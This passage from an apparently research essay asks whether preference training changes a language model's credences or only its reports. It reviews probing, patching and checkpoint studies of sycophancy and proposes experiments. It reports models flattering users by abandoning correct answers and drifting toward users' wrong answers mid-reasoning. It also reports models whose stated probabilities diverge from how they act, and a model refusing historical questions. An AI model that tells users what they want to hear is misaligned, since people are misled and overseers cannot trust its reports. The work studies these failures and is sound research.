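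Post-training had the opposite effect on judgments of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones in every base model. But the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of only 0.80, and those of the base model of Apertus, another open model, had a d′ of −0.88. After the imitation stage, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test allowed. Two other base models already answered perfectly, so post-training could not improve their scores.

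A further probe, which Laubrock trained on plain statements about cities and applied to the negated ones, suggests what had gone wrong. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, it ranked false negated statements above true ones, apparently because it detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After the imitation stage, a probe built in the same way ranked the negated statements correctly. What researchers call a truth direction may therefore track something that only tends to accompany truth. Du and colleagues used plain statements to test how well their probes transferred, so their test would not have revealed a change of this kind.

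To find where the changes occurred, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, a method called model stitching. The early layers clearly affected how well these hybrids judged, whereas the upper layers should have decided it if post-training had changed only the last step before the answer. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 as a base model and −0.04 after the imitation stage. A hybrid with its first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, and the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. Both scores fall outside the range of the two originals, so stitching also has effects of its own.

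Activation patching, which is more selective, copies the internal states at chosen positions from one checkpoint into another while both process the same prompt. At layer 16, halfway through the network, copying the states for the text itself changed almost nothing, but copying the states for the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference. The fine-tuned Apertus model rose from −0.04 to 0.41 when it received the base model's states, and the base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42 when it received the fine-tuned model's. By that depth, the two models' representations of the text were interchangeable, but the models differed in what they drew from the text at the end of the prompt.

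Post-training can change more than the read-out. In the lower layers of Apertus, the states for the text carried roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the difference. For negated statements in OLMo 2, putting the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states for the statement into the base model produced 82 per cent of the improvement. In that case, training had changed how the network encodes the statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the improved encoding.

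A small amount of training can redirect a read-out. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts. After training with correct labels, the model's d′ on the newspaper segments was 2.18, compared with −0.06 after training with random labels. On the chat messages, training with correct labels gave a d′ of −0.58, because the features that mark news as AI-written mark chat messages as human-written. Probe results on the texts themselves hardly changed.

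Another version of the experiment labelled the more formal texts as AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. This improved answers a little on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts happened to be more formal, and had no reliable effect elsewhere. Ratings that favour answers raters want to hear might redirect a read-out in a similar way, but these labels weren't based on anyone's preferences.

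Laubrock also found that post-training spread the models' log-odds over a wider range. When a prompt states that 80 per cent of the texts are by an AI instead of 20 per cent, an ideal reasoner's log-odds should rise by 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by between 0.18 and 1.40, while those of five of the six tuned models rose by between 3.67 and 10.93. The tuned models' log-odds also varied more from text to text. If training multiplies log-odds instead of adding to them, subtracting the base model's log-odds from the tuned model's doesn't isolate an approval term, because it leaves a remainder even when raters preferred neither answer.

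Preference training can therefore preserve a model's truth direction while altering the geometry and the read-out. For the question about the memory supplement, a probe might classify plain facts as well as it did before training, but no longer classify an answer that humours a hopeful user as false. The network's computation at the end of the prompt might also draw more on the user's hopes and less on what the network represents about the clinical trials. We could measure all of this correctly and still not know the model's credence that the supplement works.

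### Where agreement with the user arises

Other studies look for the parts of a model that produce sycophancy, and several focus on attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a small set of heads in the early layers carries the user's opinion. Switching these heads off greatly reduces sycophancy and leaves factual accuracy largely intact.

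*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracks the network's preference between answers from layer to layer. When the prompt contained the user's opinion, the network never strongly favoured the correct answer, and around layers 16 to 19 its preference shifted towards the user's wrong answer. This doesn't fit the idea that the model settles on the correct answer and then outputs a different one. But measuring this preference is only one way to read out what the layers contain, so a probe might still have found the correct answer in them.

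*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied how small Gemma and Llama models responded when a user politely doubted their answers. A probe on Gemma's main internal state identified sycophantic replies with 99.6 per cent accuracy. But steering along directions found this way did not help, and Gemma still abandoned about 41 per cent of its correct answers. Steering selected attention heads lowered that share from 40.7 to 34.4 per cent in Gemma and from 51.7 to 25.0 per cent in Llama. Steering Llama's heads in random directions also lowered it, to 42.7 per cent, so the chosen direction accounts for only part of the improvement.

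The sycophancy directions had little in common with the truthfulness directions that earlier researchers had found in attention heads. Their average cosine similarity was −0.22, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness made its answers more accurate but didn't stop it from giving way to users. This agrees with Ying and colleagues' finding that the tuned models represented giving way to a user differently from stating an ordinary falsehood.

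In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) report that models differ in how similarly they represent sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. They compared cases in which a model accepted a false claim it had just corrected with cases in which it endorsed an opinion after first staying neutral. In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, and a probe trained on the factual cases recognised the opinion cases with an AUROC of 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity was −0.11 and the AUROC only 0.61. A probe that detects one kind of sycophancy may therefore miss another, even in the same model.

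Models that reason in writing can also start to favor a user's wrong answer partway through their reasoning. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences that lead to this shift. In each test, a user talked about a personal matter, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before a given sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a *sycophantic anchor* if it lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points.

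In one conversation, the user said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation occur at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, by more than 200 to 1. After writing that it was leaning towards tidal waves given what had happened to the village, it favoured the user's answer by 11 to 1.

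Probes predicted coming sycophancy with 55 to 68 per cent accuracy at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and with 73 to 78 per cent accuracy at the anchors. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In the Llama-based model that Duszenko examined most closely, anchors clustered between 5 and 15 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and 41 per cent of them gave plausible but false arguments. This is roughly what we would expect if a model uses its own slanted sentence as evidence for what comes next, though the sentence may also reflect a change that was already under way.

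Some of what the probes detected was visible in the wording. For the Falcon model, a classifier that read only the text was 75.9 per cent accurate, while the probe was 67.2 per cent accurate. The probe had a large advantage only in the Llama-based model, at 91.9 per cent against 76.7.

### Which stage of training makes the difference

Most of these studies can't show whether preference training caused what they found. Ying and colleagues compared base models only with final chat models. Du and colleagues included a model that had gone through only the imitation stage, but it and the Instruct model came from different developers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of Meta's preference training. Genadi and colleagues, Baez and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Duszenko analysed post-trained models without comparing them with their base versions.

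The developers of OLMo and Apertus have published checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and Laubrock used them to follow the authorship judgments from stage to stage. The table gives the d′ of the models' answers. Each model's preference training used direct preference optimization.

| Model and texts | Base | After imitation stage | After preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, textbook summaries | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.46 |
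| Apertus, textbook summaries | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, chat messages | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.30 |

In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the decline on the textbook summaries came with the imitation stage, and preference optimization barely changed the result. Most of the other comparisons showed the same pattern, but OLMo 3 Instruct's decline on the chat messages came mainly at the preference stage. The repair of negated statements in OLMo 2 and Apertus also came with the imitation stage. For these two models, Laubrock swapped layers and states only between the base and imitation checkpoints, so the swaps didn't test what the preference stage does inside the network.

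The imitation data may help explain why the two judgments moved in opposite directions. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false. Laubrock also searched for requests to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, but found none.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports similar timing for a different ability, keeping track of information given earlier in the prompt. In OLMo 2, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at the imitation stage and then levelled off. The model failed to recall the information in 194 of 400 cases before that stage, 58 after it, and 49 after preference optimization. The paper also reports that recall in a version of OLMo 3 fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, while probe accuracy showed no clear trend. Reward training can therefore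 make answers worse without a detectable loss of information, even when the reward is unrelated to what people like to hear.

But raters have no stake in whether Bokaro is in China or who wrote a textbook summary, so the preference stage could still strongly affect claims that people want to be true. A better test would apply the sycophancy probes of Ying and colleagues to consecutive OLMo checkpoints. If ordinary truth probes still detected sycophantic answers after the imitation stage but stopped detecting them after preference optimization, that would be much stronger evidence that training on approval had changed how the model represents those answers.

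## Changed beliefs, changed reports, or no clear distinction

Suppose a base model has a credence of 0.20 that the memory supplement works, and after preference training it answers "yes" with probability 0.65. The model might now believe the claim more strongly, or it might only say "yes" more often. The 0.65 might also mix prediction with pleasing raters so thoroughly that neither description fits. Probes might show how the network's internal states changed, but not whether to call the 0.65 a belief, because people disagree about what a belief is.

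### What makes an internal state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating a model's internal state as a belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more it helps to treat it as a belief.

*Accuracy* means being right about claims we would expect the model to get right. Researchers can test this only on settled questions, and Herrmann and Levinstein list a claim about the benefits of multivitamins among those too disputed to use. They also warn that many other properties coincide with truth on settled questions, such as being true and widely believed in the West. Being likely to win approval is probably another. A probe that detected likely approval instead of truth could therefore score well on questions about capital cities but go wrong on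 multivitamins, where people's hopes conflict with the evidence.

*Coherence* means that the model's credences roughly obey the laws of probability and don't change when a claim is reworded. Suppose "it works" and "it is useless" are exact opposites, and the base model agrees with the first with probability 0.20 and the second with probability 0.80. If raters like agreement, adding an approval term of 2 to the log-odds of each raises these to 0.65 and 0.97, which sum to 1.62 instead of 1. If raters like good news, "it works" rises to 0.65 but "it is useless" falls to 0.35, so the sum is still 1. A coherence check would therefore catch the habit of agreeing but miss the consistent optimism. Asking the model about consequences that raters never judged, such as whether a blinded trial would find an improvement, could reveal the optimism.

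*Uniformity* means that one method of reading credences works across subjects. Training on approval could undermine this because raters care much more about health than about chemical symbols. Uniformity already seems imperfect, since there is evidence that tuned models represent giving in to a user differently from stating an ordinary falsehood.

*Use* means that the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain, then altering its internal state to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that state. Likewise, if the model uses its representation of the supplement claim, altering that representation should change both its shopping advice and its prediction of how a customer will do on a memory test.

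A state produced by approval can still count as a belief under any of these criteria. Wishful thinking, for example, produces beliefs, and an inflated claim could in principle meet the use criterion as well as a justified one.

### A stable credence behind a slanted report

The argument that only the report has changed has two premises. The first is that the network still contains a credence near 0.20, which responds to evidence. The second is that this credence guides the model's behaviour when nobody's approval is at stake.

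The best support for the view that training changes reports rather than beliefs comes from signs that accurate information survives training. Liang and colleagues found that a shopping assistant claimed products had features that its multiple-choice answers indicated were unlikely. Du and colleagues found that a direction separating true from false statements in a base model's activations still worked after tuning.

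*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a case that supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek's R1 refused questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or gave the official line. Its weights are public, and other groups changed this behaviour, in some cases by removing the parameters most associated with it. The edited models answered the questions and did nearly as well as before on standard tests. Removing parameters is unlikely to teach a model history, so the knowledge had probably survived the training that suppressed it.

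Lin nevertheless rejects the idea of a neutral core with a removable filter on top. Preference training changes the same weights that store a model's knowledge, so it can change what the model holds true as well as what it says. Sharing weights doesn't prove that the knowledge changed, since one network can store both a fact and a habit of avoiding it. But we can't assume that the model still has the credence it had before preference training.

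Most of the evidence that knowledge survives training concerns facts that nobody wished were different, or facts that the model could look up in its prompt. This leaves a gap for disputed claims. A fact about Tiananmen is either in the network or not, but a credence of 0.20 in a disputed claim could drift upwards without the model losing any facts.

The strongest evidence against this answer would be a model that kept treating the supplement as likely to work when a mistake would have serious consequences and there was no user to please. For example, a model managing a clinic's budget might spend money on the supplement that it could have spent on a proven treatment.

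### Lying and indifference to truth

A report can be slanted without being a lie. In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who need a view about the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who only want to make an impression and don't care whether what they say is true, though it may happen to be.

Liang and colleagues borrowed the term for their index. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, applies it to preference training in general. The paper cites Sparrow and Flenady as calling AI-generated text bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. DeVilling argues that "truth carries no gradient" in training because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone. One of the paper's examples is a model that tells a customer when a parcel should arrive although it has no access to the shipping records.

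That is too strong. Many raters can recognise some falsehoods, and OpenAI told its labelers to consider truthfulness. Even if the reward ignored truth, the tuned model's log-odds would still include the base model's. With an approval term of 2, credences of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.80 give probabilities of 0.28, 0.65 and 0.97 of answering "yes", so the answers still follow the evidence. With an approval term of 10, all three probabilities are above 0.99, so on this account a large enough approval term turns a slant into indifference.

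One can test for indifference by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. Lying is harder to establish because the speaker must be concealing a credence. DeVilling denies that language models have beliefs, and so describes the indifference as a property of the reward rather than an attitude of the model. Frankfurt's distinction doesn't settle whether a credence survived preference training, because a model could be indifferent in his sense either with an intact credence that its answers ignore or with no credence about the matter.

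### When the shifted number does the work of a belief

One argument that the belief itself has changed can start from *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss this view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire together. On his definition, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. On this view, if the 0.65 guides a model's reasoning, plans and use of tools in this way, the model believes the supplement probably works, whatever caused the 0.65.

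This argument depends on behaviour being stable enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence for that suggestive but inconclusive. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) has since added evidence from 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), and social science experiments whose results the models had to forecast. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet.

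Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They estimated it from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions generally ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case gave no detectable improvement.

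In these areas, capable models behave as if they had one degree of belief in each claim, but none of the areas involved pleasing a user. The results make it plausible that a capable model has a stable credence about the supplement, but they don't show whether that credence is 0.20 or 0.65.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated probabilities with decisions more directly. The researchers ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability is the model's real credence, the decision should contain no information about whether the patient has the condition beyond what the probability already gives. In four medical settings, the decisions did contain additional information, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

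This method could detect when approval inflates some claims more than others. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.65 for each of two treatments, but its original credence in one of them was 0.20. If it still acts on its original credences, it will choose the other treatment more often, and that treatment will work more often. Its choices then contain information missing from its stated probabilities.

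However, the method would not detect an approval term that training added equally to every claim, because the stated probabilities would still rank the claims correctly. Because Yamin and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the model's preferences, the method also could not distinguish a model that states 0.65 and acts on 0.20 from one that believes 0.65 and is cautious about acting.

The same problem affects the interpretationist argument. Suppose a bottle of the supplement costs 1 and is worth 3 if it works. Buying it has an expected value of 0.95 for a model with a credence of 0.65 that it works, and −0.40 for a model with a credence of 0.20. But the second model will also buy the bottle if it values pleasing the customer at 1. We therefore can't tell from a model's behaviour in front of a customer whether it has an inflated belief or an ordinary belief and a desire to please.

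Changing the listener can help distinguish a changed belief from a changed report. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to deceive them about different things, so someone who plays both buyers can expose him. A researcher could ask about the supplement as a hopeful customer and then as a pharmacologist who gives no hint of the answer she wants. If the 0.65 appeared only for the customer, that would count heavily against a changed belief.

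### One number for predicting and pleasing

Both answers assume that the network has a credence in the claim and that preference training either changed that credence or left it alone, but this may be wrong. Pretraining and preference training adjust the same distribution, and the distribution alone doesn't show how much of the 0.65 came from each. If nothing else in the network shows it either, there may be no fact about what the model believes apart from what it has learned to say.

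In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant argued that after fine-tuning, a model's numbers represent some kind of "goodness" instead of probabilities, meaning how good a continuation is by the standards of the fine-tuning. On this view, we don't know what the model has learned to treat as good.

Suppose we train one model on approval until it answers "yes" with probability 0.65, then train another by ordinary prediction to imitate the first model's answers. The imitator's 0.65 is an accurate forecast of the first model's text, while the first model's 0.65 is the result of rewarding welcome answers. Their output distributions are identical, so we can't tell from outputs alone which kind of probability a model is producing. But the networks might still differ internally, so the thought experiment doesn't rule out a distinction.

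Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives the standard illustration, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the detective should change the notes. Beliefs are like the notes and should fit the world, while desires are like the list, which the world should fit.

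A base model's probabilities reflect the text it was trained on, rather than facts about supplements. Preference training then adjusts the same probabilities to match what people want to read. If the trained model gives a 0.65 probability that a useless supplement works, it is unclear whether that is a mistake, because that depends on whether the number is supposed to measure the evidence or how much people like the answer.

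Some philosophers accept states that have both directions of fit, which J. E. J. Altham named "besires". Ruth Millikan gives the example of a honeybee's dance, which shows where the nectar is and also sends other bees to fetch it, so the idea of such a state isn't absurd. But David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that there are limits on how far a single number can serve as both a degree of belief and a degree of desire.

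Lewis argued against the view that how much someone wants a thing always equals her credence that the thing is good. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 that she will take a supplement and 0.4 that taking it is good. On this view, her desire to take it is also 0.4. In decision theory, that desire is an average over the possibilities in which she takes the supplement, so learning that she will take it doesn't change the desire. If desire and credence are always equal, learning this can't change her credence that taking it is good either. The two claims must therefore be independent, so her credence is 0.2 that both are true and 0.7 that at least one is.

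A reliable friend then tells her only that at least one of the two claims is true. Her credence that taking the supplement is good rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Her desire to take it stays at 0.4, because the news rules out none of the possibilities in which she takes it. The two numbers were equal before the news and differ afterwards, although she reasoned correctly throughout.

The argument doesn't transfer directly to language models. Lewis assumes an agent who updates by Bayes' rule and has the kind of values decision theory describes. Raters also approve of a sentence, not of the supplement's working. But a similar conflict arises for the 0.65. A new clinical trial should change a credence that the supplement works, while news that raters have become stricter about health claims should change only the value of saying that it works. A single number can't be updated correctly as both,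 so if the 0.65 serves both purposes, we should expect it to sometimes respond to evidence in ways that no credence would, and so do badly on the coherence criterion.

Experimenters can separate the influence of the evidence from that of the user's hopes by varying one while keeping the other fixed, much as Murthy and colleagues varied the star rating of a cake. But a successful separation might show only that the number the model reports has two causes. An economist can likewise estimate how much a house's size and view each contribute to its price, even though the price isn't made of two smaller prices.

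Better evidence would be a separation that the network itself uses. In Smolin and Wilder's model, the log-odds of choosing an action in response to prompt $j$ are

$$a_j + b_j \log\frac{z}{1-z},$$

where $a_j$ is a leaning that belongs to the prompt and $b_j$ measures how strongly the credence affects the choice. If only the reports had changed, $z$ would stay near 0.20, and $a_j$ would be higher for prompts from hopeful users. Suppose one value of $z$ predicted a model's decisions about the supplement in every other setting, and a fixed leaning accounted for what it told hopeful users. That would be strong evidence against the view that there is no distinction to draw.

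### Whose belief it would be

Some researchers think it is a mistake to talk about a model's beliefs at all. Lin holds that language models lack unified beliefs and intentions, however competent they are at particular tasks. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) advises caution about taking talk of beliefs too seriously for simple conversational agents. A common argument against attributing beliefs to a language model is that it only predicts text.

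Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's training goal with the way it achieves that goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, and tracking the truth about many things helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track some truths because doing so helps it predict text. The reply shows that beliefs are possible but doesn't show that any model has them.

If a language model has no beliefs, preference training can't change its beliefs or make it lie. But we could still ask whether the 0.65 affects a clinic's purchases or only conversations with hopeful customers. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which lets us ask such questions without first deciding whether a model has a mind.

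Shanahan and colleagues attribute a model's apparent beliefs to a character that the network simulates, much as an improvising actor would. In their view, the network has no beliefs of its own. They distinguish three ways a character can say something false. If it is making things up, regenerating the answer should give widely varying results. If it is speaking in good faith from incorrect information, the answer should stay much the same. If it is being deceptive, it may also answer consistently, but its story should change with what the listener already knows. They were writing mainly about base models, and they warn that the distinction between network and character may start to break down after fine-tuning.

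Marks and colleagues extend the idea to tuned models. They suggest that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, whose beliefs can differ from the network's, just as a novelist who knows the boiling point of water can write a character who gets it wrong. Preference training might then select an Assistant who sincerely thinks the supplement works, while the network still represents the evidence as weak. In that case, training would have changed the character's belief but not the network's credence, so the Assistant's claim that the supplement works would not be a lie.

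They illustrate how misleading this could be with a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might produce an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, in which case the denial would be true. Training on approval could similarly make the network switch to a more optimistic character whenever a user sounds hopeful.

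How deep a character's beliefs go can partly be tested by experiment. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and then assert false claims from the figure's time, such as that light travels through an ether. They checked whether the model defended a claim after hearing that many experts disagreed, and whether it reasoned from the claim when answering another question. They also applied a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

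The table shows their results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The character training combined direct preference optimization, which used another model's in-character answers as the preferred ones, with further training on the character's descriptions of itself. The last row is for a model that had become harmful in unrelated conversations after being trained on bad medical advice. Its false claims covered many subjects, but the rise in its probe score is for the historical claims whose scores changed most.

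| Training | Defended false claims | Reasoned from false claims | Rise in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating in-character answers | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Bad medical advice | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

Imitation changed what the model said much more than how it represented the claims. The other two kinds of training had deeper effects, so training that changes a model's answers can also change its representations. Character training used the same algorithm as much preference training, so it is reasonable to worry that training on human approval could also have deeper effects. But character training involved no raters, and Sturgeon and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference optimization from that of the self-descriptions.

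The challenge test would also need changing to test for sycophancy. A model that has learned to please people may drop a claim as soon as someone objects, even if its credence in the claim is high. It would be more informative to ask a question whose answer depends on the claim but which gives no sign of what the user wants.

### A test with prices

A researcher could infer which credence the model is using from the highest price it will pay to act on the claim. Suppose the model buys treatments for a clinic, nobody reads its messages, and a supplement would be worth 100 to the clinic if it works. A buyer that cares only about expected benefit will pay up to 20 if its credence that the supplement works is 0.20, and up to 65 if its credence is 0.65. The researcher would vary the price to find where the model stops buying, then describe the same choice as a bet or as a rule for when to act.

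| Situation | Only the report changed | The belief changed | No clear distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hopeful user asks | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A neutral researcher asks | near 0.20 | near 0.65 | depends on the wording |
| Highest price when buying for the clinic | near 20 | near 65 | depends on how the choice is described |

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that bets could reveal a model's beliefs, because a model can't receive the money and may not want it. Smolin and Wilder's results are more encouraging. When they stated the stakes in their prompts, they could use capable models' decisions under some descriptions of a choice to predict their decisions under another. The models therefore seem to take the stated stakes into account, even without a reason to care about them.

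A high price could have other explanations. Some models may be too willing to buy, so the researcher would need a comparison with an unwelcome claim that had the same credence before training. For example, the model could decide how much to pay to replace a food additive that might harm memory. If it overpaid in both cases, approval for good news would not be the reason. The researcher should also run the test without written reasoning, because the model might write an encouraging summary of the trials and then treat it as evidence.

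A low price would be easier to misread, because a purchasing task may look so unlike the conversations used in preference training that the trained habit doesn't appear. The model would then be acting on its old credence in this task, but it might act on the new one in tasks that look more like a chat. Researchers could test whether the format alone raises the price by gradually making the task more like a conversation without revealing what anyone hopes is true.

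The price might also fall between the two predictions. If the model paid up to 40, it would be acting on a credence of 0.40, which is about halfway between 0.20 and 0.65 in log-odds. About half of the approval term would then have changed the credence that guides its purchases, and the rest would affect only what it tells users.
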